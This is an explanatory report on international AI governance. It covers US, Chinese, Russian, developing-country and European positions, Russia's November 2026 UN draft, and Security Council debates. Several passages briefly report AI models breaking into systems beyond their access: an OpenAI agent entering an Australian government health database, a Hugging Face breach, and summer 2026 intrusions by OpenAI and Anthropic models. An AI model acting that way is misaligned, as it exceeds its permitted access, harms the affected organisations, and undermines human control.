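1. AI changes faster than international institutions can write rules for it.
2. China and other rivals would help to write any UN rules and would shape them to their own advantage.
3. Rules from a global body would slow the development and use of AI, so people would lose some of its benefits.
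4. Governments that answer to voters should make the rules, and a global regulator would answer to no voters.

The conclusion is that each country should regulate AI for itself and cooperate with others only on specific threats.

There is good evidence that international institutions are slow. Parties to the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and by 2019 had agreed only on non-binding principles. The Scientific Panel published its first report about 21 months after the Advisory Body recommended creating the panel, and AI agents became much more capable in that time.

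But governments at the UN are slow mainly when they disagree. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council adopted resolution 1373, a US-drafted text that obliges every state to make financing terrorism a crime. National lawmaking can be slow too. In September 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements, and the executive order Trump signed in June only asked companies to let the government review models before release, as Nextgov reported. The argument that the UN is too slow therefore works well against detailed technical rules that diplomats would have to keep rewriting, but less well against a short agreement on one danger.

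The worry about rivals also has some basis. By 2019 Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many UN members are not democracies, and their governments might welcome a standard that made surveillance easier. But China's negotiators have an easier task if the Americans stay away. Supporters of the American position can reply that taking part gives legitimacy to a text that the United States could only soften. That is fair where a majority decides, as in the Assembly, but not where one country can block the text.

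The United States also wants to influence other countries' rules. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports aims to get American technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Kratsios answers that buyers will own the infrastructure American companies build for them and can adapt the models to their own languages. This is truer of an open model running on a country's own computers than of a service such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI can change or withdraw.

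Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation for abundance but was left unrealised for decades. The comparison supports his case against a global regulator less than it seems to, because national regulators, construction costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed reactor construction far more than the International Atomic Energy Agency did. France, a member of the agency, still gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. The history of nuclear power is a warning about excessive caution by any regulator, national or international.

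Separate national rules also have drawbacks. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, partly because complying with fifty different sets of rules burdens companies. By the same reasoning, 193 sets of national rules would be worse, and common testing standards could save developers money. The administration can answer that Congress can set one rule for all fifty states, while the world has no equivalent body. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a lack of public trust was holding back AI adoption in the United States, and that policies to safeguard the public were necessary to earn that trust. He and his opponents therefore agree that some safeguards are worth having but disagree about who should write them.

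This makes accountability the most important of the four premises, and also the hardest to rebut. A global regulator's officials would answer to governments, many of which do not hold free elections, and an American who disliked a decision could not vote anyone out over it. Its mistakes would also affect every country at once. If countries have different rules, governments can at least compare the results.

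Those who disagree can point out that a treaty would bind the United States only if two-thirds of the Senate, which American voters elect, approved it. They can also say that accountability to voters works poorly when the harm is abroad. Australians, for example, had no vote on the American rules that governed OpenAI when one of its agents got into an Australian government health database. According to the United Nations transcript, Sierra Leone's foreign minister argued more broadly at the Council's 2025 debate that a few countries and companies held immense power over AI, and that the rest of the world needed a global framework to limit the consequences.

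The American argument also assumes that the danger is small or speculative, as Kratsios and Trump have both said it is. Global rules could still be worth having if they prevented a catastrophe, even if they were slow and unaccountable and held back useful products. The Hugging Face breach does not prove Kratsios and Trump wrong, since it was not a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as an ideological fixation.

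### What the United States refuses and what it has accepted

The United States opposes a global AI regulator, but it is more open to international coordination than its speeches suggest. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reported. He also saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (convincing AI-made images, video or audio). The administration had not yet decided how far this coordination should go.

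The United States had already partly supported UN work on cybersecurity. In its *Explanation of vote* at the General Assembly's 2025 session, it said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about UN talks on the security of computer networks. It recognised the importance of the permanent forum that follows those talks, but insisted that the forum must not add "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget.

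| Subject | American position | When | Binding on states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global regulator or central control of AI | Refused | September 2025; repeated in September 2026 | It would be, if it could enforce rules |
| The Scientific Panel's membership | Voted against | February 2026 | No |
| The Global Dialogue | Called an overreach of the UN's mandate | February 2026 | No |
| UN talks on the security of computer networks | Joined the consensus, with a warning about cost | 2025 | No |
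| Coordination on cyberattacks, infrastructure and deepfakes | Open to it, but undecided | June 2026 | No rule proposed |
| Using AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons | Trump proposed it | September 2025 | The ban is; the proposal was not |
| A channel with China for AI incidents | Agreed | September 2026 | No |

The administration is most willing to cooperate when the threat is specific and no new body is created with authority over governments. The deal with China, which the Center on International Cooperation calls narrow, meets both conditions, as does the voluntary safety accord that Trump signed with technology companies later the same month. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons also addresses a specific threat, but it would be binding, and the United States has accepted nothing in the table that would create a new legal duty concerning AI.

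Governments voted on the Panel and the Dialogue again in an Assembly committee in November 2026. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so other members can renew both bodies in 2027 over its objections, just as they appointed the Panel's members. Paying for the two bodies may be harder, because they rely on existing UN resources for their staff and the United States is assessed for 22% of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member.

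## China, Russia and developing countries on equal say and access

Kratsios told the Council that each country's elected representatives should make its rules for AI. China, Russia and many developing countries defend national sovereignty as firmly as he does, but they think sovereignty gives every state a claim to help set international rules. They want governments to discuss AI mainly at the UN, where each state has one vote in the General Assembly. They also want poorer countries to get the chips, data and skills to use AI and build it themselves. China, Russia and these developing countries agree much less about what companies and armies should be forbidden to do.

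### The argument for equal votes and wider access

The first argument for the UN is that a government may have no part in the decision to release an AI system that harms its people. A system built in California or Hangzhou can put a call-centre worker in Manila out of work or help someone attack a hospital's computers in Lusaka. The second is that a dangerous model can run wherever there is a suitable data centre, so a rule needs enforcement in many countries, and a government is more likely to enforce a rule it helped to write.

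Equal votes for states do not give people an equal say, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many governments represent their people at the UN without having won a free election. A majority in the General Assembly also cannot bind the countries where the leading developers work. The argument for equal say therefore supports hearing every government before the rules are settled more strongly than it supports letting a majority settle them.

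Access to AI matters to these governments partly because it could make limits on it acceptable. A country that gains little from AI has little reason to pay inspectors or pass laws to control it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered a similar bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Many of those states complain that the nuclear powers have not done what they promised, which gives developing countries a reason to want early, concrete access to AI.

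Whether wider access makes AI more dangerous depends on what is shared. Developing countries mostly ask for computing power, training and systems that work in their own languages, little of which would help anyone make a weapon. Poor access can itself be a safety problem, as in the Panel's example of a medical mistranslation in Tigrinya. Sharing copies of the most capable models is riskier, because a developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

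### China's initiative and its new organisation

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The initiative is a non-binding statement of principles. Its central claim is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, and supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

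In the initiative, China also called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and said developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. These proposals are close to what Guterres and Bengio want, though China gave no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

In July 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-sponsored text on capacity-building, a little over three months after the American resolution. Both were non-binding and passed by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said China proposed its text because the gap between rich and poor countries was widening. He called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. He also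 objected to planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, which he thought could split the world's standards and rules.

China has also proposed a body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host the organization in that city. In the summer of 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, Tanner and colleagues reported. Those countries make up about 15% of the UN's membership. Signing a treaty usually does not bind a country until its government ratifies it.

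The organisation is in some tension with China's argument that the UN is the right place because every country is represented there. With 29 signatories, it has less of the legitimacy that China says matters. China can reply that the organisation is open to others and would do practical work, such as training and sharing technology, for which the Assembly has no budget. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a body based in Shanghai would also give China more influence than its one vote among 193 in the Assembly.

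At the Council meeting of September 2026, Fu asked for stronger rules, an emergency response to AI incidents and cooperation across borders. China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI incidents that same month, so they are closer on emergencies than the Russian technology site CNews suggested. Its article *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) described Fu's call for restrictions and the American refusal of global governance as opposites.

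Some evidence suggests that China's interest in safety is serious. Since August 2023 it has had binding rules for public generative AI services, which require security assessments for those that could influence public opinion. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that discussed loss of human control. But the 2023 rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese official and a European one could therefore both support "AI safety" at the UN while the Chinese official was thinking partly of political speech, so an agreement would have to specify the danger it covered.

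China's opposition to trade barriers is less consistent. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China imposed its own export controls on several rare earth metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. It seems to object to barriers that hold China back, not to export controls in general.

### Safety limits or fewer barriers

Export controls matter in these debates because computing power is one of the few parts of AI that a government can withhold. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies, including American, Taiwanese and Dutch ones, dominate the supply of these chips and the machines that make them. The United States can slow a rival's progress by requiring licences for sales abroad, without regulating what AI may do.

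American supporters of the controls regard them as a safety measure. In January 2025 Amodei argued for tighter controls on chips for China, partly to stop an authoritarian government from gaining a military lead through AI. China sees the same policy as a way to defend a monopoly in the name of security. The controls can keep dangerous capabilities from a hostile army, but they also keep computing power from hospitals and universities, and they give China less reason to accept limits written by the United States.

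The controls have also worried countries that are not rivals of the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted 18 close allies and capped chip exports to most other countries, including India and nearly all of Africa. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply, but the governments facing caps had seen that the United States could limit their access to computing power with a single rule.

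Russia mainly wants fewer barriers to access and has resisted limits that would affect its army. Western sanctions have cut it off from most advanced chips since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a First Committee draft on military AI that 165 states supported, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft only encouraged states to address the risks. A year later the United States joined them in opposing a similar text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

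Russia also voted against a 2025 draft on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. According to the UN, 118 states voted in favour and nine voted against, including France. China did not vote against the draft. China has been more willing than Russia to accept language about risk, though the two may sound alike when they talk about monopoly.

In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the most powerful Cray supercomputer it wanted, for fear of military use, and by 1991 Indian engineers had built their own, the PARAM 8000. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. In November 2023 India and Russia were among the five states that voted against the First Committee's first draft resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. India therefore tends to see both export controls and new weapons treaties as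 ways for established powers to keep an advantage. It also welcomed Kratsios to New Delhi in February 2026, when he was offering American AI for export, so it is not choosing China or Russia as its supplier.

The Group of 77 and China has 134 members, including oil states, island states and some of the world's poorest countries. When the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group about equitable access, capacity-building and sovereignty, according to the UN. Nearly all members agree on these subjects. The Group is less likely to take a common position on export controls that hurt some members far more than others, or on safety limits that would constrain China's developers but hardly any other member's.

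African governments want access to AI at least as much as the others do, and several have also asked for prohibitions. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they backed a proposed $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. A year earlier, West African states meeting in Freetown called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Their armies are more likely to face such weapons than to build them, which is probably why they differ from India and Russia on a treaty.

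| Government or group | Main request at the UN | Position on safety limits | Position on barriers to technology | Russia's draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Equal rights to develop AI; stronger rules and emergency response | Supports human control and risk testing in principle | Opposes American controls but uses its own | For |
| Russia | A central role for the UN; no monopoly | Opposes new limits on military AI | Wants them lowered | Sponsor |
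| India | Access and development | Voted against the 2023 draft on autonomous weapons | Long-standing objection to technology denial | For |
| Group of 77 | Access, capacity-building and sovereignty | No detailed common position | Wants wider access | Divided |
| African states | Money, computing power and skills | West African states want a treaty on autonomous weapons | Want wider access | No common position; Zambia abstained |

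### Russia's draft and the vote of 24 November 2026

Russia submitted its draft to the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee for economic and financial matters. Russia's UN mission, quoted by 72news.ru in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), gave the draft's title as "Support for the functioning" of the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft.

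In the draft's 13 paragraphs, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. It would also oppose a small group of countries and corporations monopolising AI and call for broader access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but other Russian press accounts match its summary.

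Another clause says that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to the newspaper Kommersant in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The wording nearly matches that of resolution 78/265, which the United States sponsored in 2024. None of the provisions that Russian diplomats publicised would limit what a developer may build, or require models to be tested or any country to share its technology.

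The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports 47. The figure of 47 is better sourced and brings the total to 183, the same as for another draft at that meeting. But EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade draft, so it may have repeated the number by mistake. The discrepancy does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count towards the majority.

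The reports also differ on the date. EconoTimes gives 25 November, the date of the press release, while Russia's mission gives 24 November. The mission must be right, because Sputnik published the result before midnight in New York on the 24th.

The opponents gave different reasons, and few of them objected to the Panel or the Dialogue themselves:

- **United States:** the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them all equally.
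- **United Kingdom:** the vote showed that the text did not have consensus.
- **European Union, represented by Ireland:** the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed its substance.
- **Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand:** their objections were mainly about procedure.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against it. Britain's argument is partly circular, since Britain helped prevent the consensus whose absence it regretted. But consensus matters for a non-binding text, which gets most of its influence from the number and importance of the governments that support it.

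The EU's objection is more substantial. The separate process is most likely the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments will decide the future of both bodies. Diplomats often reuse wording from earlier resolutions because governments have already accepted it. If the Assembly adopts a sentence about monopoly now, Russia can propose the same sentence for the review and argue that it has already been agreed. Western governments that disliked the wording therefore had a reason to vote against it, even though it would not oblige them to do anything.

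Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting the rules for it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft's supporters did not want a few governments and companies to decide for them how to develop digital technology. He thought Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid.

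Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. It evidently saw some risk that the text, or later use of it, would change the direction of the two bodies' work. The EU had a similar concern, but Mexico did not think it was reason enough to vote no.

Zambia abstained because no money had been secured to help developing and least developed countries take a meaningful part in the second session of the Dialogue, which they have an equal right to attend. Zambia led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact with Sweden, and with China it founded a group of states at the UN that promotes AI capacity-building, so its abstention is hard to attribute to indifference to access or hostility to the UN. Almost every government has a mission in New York, where the second session will take place, so most could send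 someone. But a small mission may have only a few diplomats to cover all of the UN's work, and flying in an AI specialist costs money.

### Whether the draft was a bid for influence

The suspicion that Russia wanted influence more than it wanted to help the two bodies is based on its record and timing. In July 2023 Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that scientific discussion of AI could take several years, but by November 2026 his colleague was accusing the West of delay. In September 2024 Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, whose annex contained the proposals for both the Panel and the Dialogue. It lost by 143 votes to 7, with Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea on its side. The amendment was about interference in countries' domestic affairs, not AI, but its backers had not been early supporters of the two bodies.

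The same four governments withheld support from the 2024 text on military AI, with Russia and North Korea voting against it and Belarus and Nicaragua abstaining. Russia's 2026 draft leaves out military uses, so it would put no pressure on Russia in the field where it most wants freedom. The Assembly had already made the same exclusion in 2025, when it limited both bodies to non-military AI.

The usual split between rich and poor countries does not fully explain the result either. In November 2025 the Second Committee approved a text on information and communications technologies for development with only Argentina and the United States against and Israel abstaining, according to the UN. European governments and Japan did not usually vote against UN texts on digital development at the time. Something about this draft's sponsor, wording or timing led them to vote differently, and their stated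 reasons suggest that timing was a large part of the explanation.

Chumakov replied that the text was free of politics. According to Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), he also said that Russia had incorporated proposals from different regional groups. Russia promised more consultations before the plenary vote. EconoTimes reports that Russia denied creating duplicate processes. The publicised provisions support that denial, because they establish no new body and the draft's title refers only to the two existing ones.

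The sponsors could also say that any government that drafts a resolution is seeking influence. The United States drafted one in March 2024 and China drafted another in July, and both passed without a vote. Brazil, India and Mexico do not follow Russian instructions at the UN, and they had their own reasons to support a text on access and monopoly. The criticism therefore explains why Russia chose this subject and moment better than it explains the 79 votes.

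Russia spoke of the majority, but only about 41% of the UN's members voted for the draft on developing countries' access to AI. The Group of 77 alone has 134 members, so more than 50 of them did not vote for it. Some may have been absent, and others may have shared Zambia's worry about money or disliked the sponsors. In February, 117 states had voted for the Panel's members, so support for the Panel and the Dialogue seems wider than support for Russia's way of backing them.

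The plenary was due to vote on the draft in December 2026. In 2024 the Assembly acted on the Second Committee's texts in the second half of December, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*, so a result by early December 2026 would have been unusually quick. Such a text normally needs only a simple majority of those voting for or against, so the draft will probably pass unless many supporters change their minds. The abstentions matter most because Russia's promised consultations could most easily win over governments that abstained in November.

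## Britain, South Korea and the European Union as conveners

Britain and the European Union opposed Russia's draft, but they want international rules for AI. Since 2023 Britain, South Korea, France and Latvia have each used a month as president of the Security Council to hold a discussion of AI. None of them asked the Council to vote on a resolution.

A presidency can steer a meeting by picking the outside speakers and by circulating a concept note. This short paper, which most presidencies provide, states the meeting's purpose and lists questions for members. Nobody has to answer the questions, and many ministers read speeches prepared with little regard to them.

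### What each convener put to the Council

Britain gave its July 2023 meeting the title "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security", according to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. Cleverly told members that they urgently needed to shape the global governance of AI because it "knows no borders", and warned that it could help both states and armed groups to obtain weapons, ThePrint reported. He proposed that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, but these principles included little detail about what a developer would have to do. The meeting also helped to advertise the AI safety summit that Britain was preparing to host that November.

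South Korea sent round its concept note six days before the debate of September 2025. Security Council Report summarised four of its questions:

- How can states use AI, and guide its development, to advance peace and security?
- How can the Council help to ensure that AI complies with international law and supports work such as mediation, early warning and peacekeeping?
- Which risks from misuse are most immediate, and what can the Council do about them with its existing tools?
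- How can the Council strengthen other international efforts on responsible AI?

Only the third question was mainly about danger, and it covered misuse, not loss of control. South Korea also invited members to share good practice in using AI, including in their armed forces. Questions this broad let nearly every government say something but did not push anyone towards a decision. President Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the debate, was as worried about exclusion as about accidents. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain.

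France chose a narrower subject. A week before the September 2026 meeting, a French diplomatic source said it was necessary to discuss the "existential threat" that AI could pose to humanity, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). Barrot gave his reasons that October in an article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, although both companies had promised better security. He thought governments would be naive to believe they had heard about every such incident.

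Latvia widened the subject again in November. Its debate covered the use of new technologies at every stage of a conflict, from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery, according to WAM (2026). Latvia had also proposed an informal group of experts at France's meeting to take the Council's work further. Latvia and Greece set up the group on 23 October, Elbalad News (2026) reported, and it first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

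Greece held its own debate, on emerging technologies and maritime security, on 29 October, and Latvia's ambassador thanked it for doing so in *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate* (2026). France, Greece and Latvia therefore all took up new technology during consecutive presidencies of the Security Council. The three governments did cooperate, but their presidencies were consecutive because the Council rotates the post in alphabetical order, so the sequence alone is not evidence of a campaign.

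### Barrot's framework and Britain's G20 promise

In a speech to French business leaders in late August, Barrot had called for a "discipline" for AI. Companies would evaluate models before deployment, monitor them afterwards and report incidents, and states would share what they learned, according to KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA*. He insisted that this would not hold back innovation, which matters commercially to France because it is home to Mistral, one of the few European companies that build large general-purpose models.

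At the Council he called for an international framework to regulate AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported. In October, after a video meeting organised by the leaders of Finland and Norway, he wrote on X that common rules needed mechanisms to make sure companies and states followed them. He did not say whether the framework should be a treaty, who would run the mechanisms or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In his article, he calls the September meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is "irreversible".

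Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, gave the Council three priorities on the same day, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first was safety, meaning more rigorous testing and a system of assurance that would let governments trust a model. The second was transparency, so governments can see what the companies are doing. The third was resilience, because people will misuse AI even if governments test every model. David Lammy, speaking for Britain as deputy prime minister in the 2025 debate, had said resilience was the only way forward, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. In a year, Britain had moved from mainly preparing for powerful AI to asking for some control over how companies build it.

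Miliband also promised that Britain would put AI "at the heart" of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had made the same promise to the General Assembly a day earlier. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" with close ties to the United States and decent relations with China and India, and said it would work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* in the Otago Daily Times.

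The plan has since become a little more concrete. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). He hopes to conclude it at a leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form the compact would take, and both the United States and China would need to accept it, according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a London research institute, also writes that Burnham would need both countries' acceptance in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer on 27 November that the government would publish its full priorities after the G20 summit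 in Miami.

G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, and the declarations are not binding. Trump's refusal of global governance would therefore matter as much in Manchester as in the Council. A compact could avoid this obstacle if each government applied the same tests under its own law, which is close to what Kratsios says he prefers. But the United States might then accept the compact because it would change little.

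### European law as a model

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already applies to the companies whose executives briefed the Council. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

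| Subject | EU AI Act | Barrot's proposals | British proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk | Evaluation before deployment | Rigorous testing and independent checks |
| Incidents | Developers must report serious ones to the EU's AI Office | Companies report; states share information | Reporting under the proposed compact |
| Government access | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model | Greater transparency | "Full and total visibility" of new frontier models |
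| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mechanisms he has not specified | Not yet specified |

Barrot's proposals have a lot in common with the Act, so an international framework based on them would require little more of companies that already comply in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in September 2023 that the Act, then still a draft, was "a blueprint for the whole world". She had some reason for confidence, since Brazil and other countries had modelled privacy laws on the EU's data protection regulation. Companies also sometimes apply a European rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more.

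At the UN the EU has been more modest, supporting common principles and compatible rules without asking other states to copy the Act. The EU as an institution did not speak at the September 2026 meeting. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* points out that this was procedurally normal, because the Council's members are states, but that it left the debate without a precise comparison between the standards the companies proposed and the duties the EU was already trying to apply to them. France could have arranged that comparison. South Korea had let Costa address the 2025 debate, and an official from the AI Office could have told members which of Altman's and Amodei's requests were already law in 27 countries.

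EU members also want different things from the Council. Denmark argued for global governance and regulation of large technology companies. Greece wanted the Council to examine how AI affects peace and security but leave technical rules to specialised bodies. Its main concern was human responsibility for military decisions, including nuclear ones. Poland's president had said in 2025 that the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. These positions are compatible, but the three countries would write quite different first drafts.

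Britain differs from the EU mainly in how it gets information from companies. It has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' cooperation. Miliband called the companies' promise of visibility an "offer" that both sides should follow through on. Without a statute, the government could do little if a company withdrew that offer. But Britain's institute has tested leading models since 2023 and works closely with its American counterpart, and a legal right to inspect models is of limited use to officials who lack the expertise to assess them.

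Britain has also stayed closer to Washington. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of France's AI summit. That may help Burnham as a broker, but it gives EU governments a reason to be careful about his single set of standards. If the standards were weaker than the AI Act, companies would cite them in Brussels as grounds for loosening the Act. The EU is a full member of the G20, so it will at least take part in the discussions there.

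### Why they want to leave the Panel's and Dialogue's mandates alone

Most of these governments have supported the two UN bodies. In the same 2023 speech, von der Leyen called for a panel on AI like the IPCC, and Spain, Estonia and South Korea have since supplied negotiators or co-chairs. Few of the leading developers are European or South Korean, so European and South Korean governments depend more than the American government does on independent experts, such as those on the Panel, to tell them what the newest models can do.

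When Britain and the EU opposed Russia's text in November, they mostly cited consensus and timing. They probably also fear the results of renegotiating the 2025 resolution. European governments value its references to human rights and its Panel, whose reports no government can edit. If the Assembly reopened the resolution, the United States could try to narrow it and Russia could try to add its language on monopoly. Europeans could ask for a stronger Dialogue, but governments already weakened that part in 2025.

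The drawback of this caution is that the current mandates also give the Panel no right to information from companies, so it cannot look for the unreported incidents that Barrot suspects. European governments can defend the existing text until the review in September 2027, when they will have to decide whether to risk the human rights language to get the Panel better access.

### Whether a debate without a text has any effect

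The case against the conveners is that a minister can deplore the dangers of AI in a debate, and appear alongside Sam Altman, without agreeing to anything. When a government proposes a draft, the others must say which sentences they reject, so it becomes clear who is blocking what. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes a Security Council that has debated AI repeatedly but still has no structured access to technical expertise and does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries. The paper attributes this mostly to a lack of political will, since the Council already has much of the machinery it would need.

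The conveners can answer that a draft might leave them worse off. The same analysis concludes that even a new subsidiary body or agenda item would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists. A vetoed resolution would put the Council's division on record, and Russia or the United States could cite the vote as proof that AI is outside the Council's remit. Proposing a text doesn't guarantee progress in other forums either. Around 100 countries pushed in Geneva in November 2026 for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons but failed to get them.

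Earlier Security Council debates on new subjects had mixed results. In January 2000 the United States used its presidency to hold a debate on AIDS, the Council's first on a health issue. Six months later the Council adopted resolution 1308, which dealt mainly with HIV among peacekeepers. Britain convened the first debate on climate change in April 2007, and more followed, but Russia vetoed a resolution on climate and security that Ireland and Niger put to the vote in December 2021. AI looks more like climate change so far, because a permanent member objects to the idea of global rules. The AIDS resolution suggests that a resolution has a better chance if it concerns something the Council runs, such as peacekeeping.

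The conveners can also point to a joint declaration that followed their meetings. Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for it on 9 November 2026, mostly by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September Council meeting among the efforts that laid the groundwork, and commits the participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and that the developers agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. It is hard to credit the Council with much of this, since France was already organising international meetings on AI and the summer's incidents would have given it a reason to hold another.

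Latvia's expert group is better evidence, because a member proposed it at one Council meeting and it existed a month later. The group is informal and cannot decide anything, but it could give members the regular technical advice they lack. It may not last, because Greece and Latvia agreed to co-chair it during 2026 and Greece leaves the Council on 31 December.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation goes further, arguing that the debates can help create customary international law, which arises when states follow a practice consistently and believe the law requires it. In its view, governments that keep endorsing an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly gradually build up such law and make the opposite position harder to defend. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, where several rivals have said that humans must make the decision. It is much less plausible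 for frontier models, because the United States has rejected global governance at the same meetings, and a rule can hardly become customary while the country with the most leading developers openly disputes it.

The conveners could test their argument by proposing a presidential statement that invites the Panel's co-chairs to brief the Council once a year. This would regulate nobody, and it would bring the subject before the Council regardless of who held the presidency. The statement would need the agreement of all fifteen members, including the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership. If even this modest step failed, the conveners would have good grounds for taking their proposals to the G20 or smaller groups.

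## Whether agreement is likelier among all states or a few

Guterres, China and most developing countries want international rules on AI to come from the UN, where all 193 member states take part. Britain is preparing a compact for the G20, and the United States prefers to deal with one rival or a few partners at a time. Governments and companies have made agreements on AI outside the UN since 2023, so the records of the two approaches can now be compared.

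### The argument for including every state

The practical argument for including all states is that rules covering only some would leave havens for developers in the others. American chip controls already have a version of this problem. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even a friendly, law-abiding state could become a haven if it has no officials who know how to inspect a data centre.

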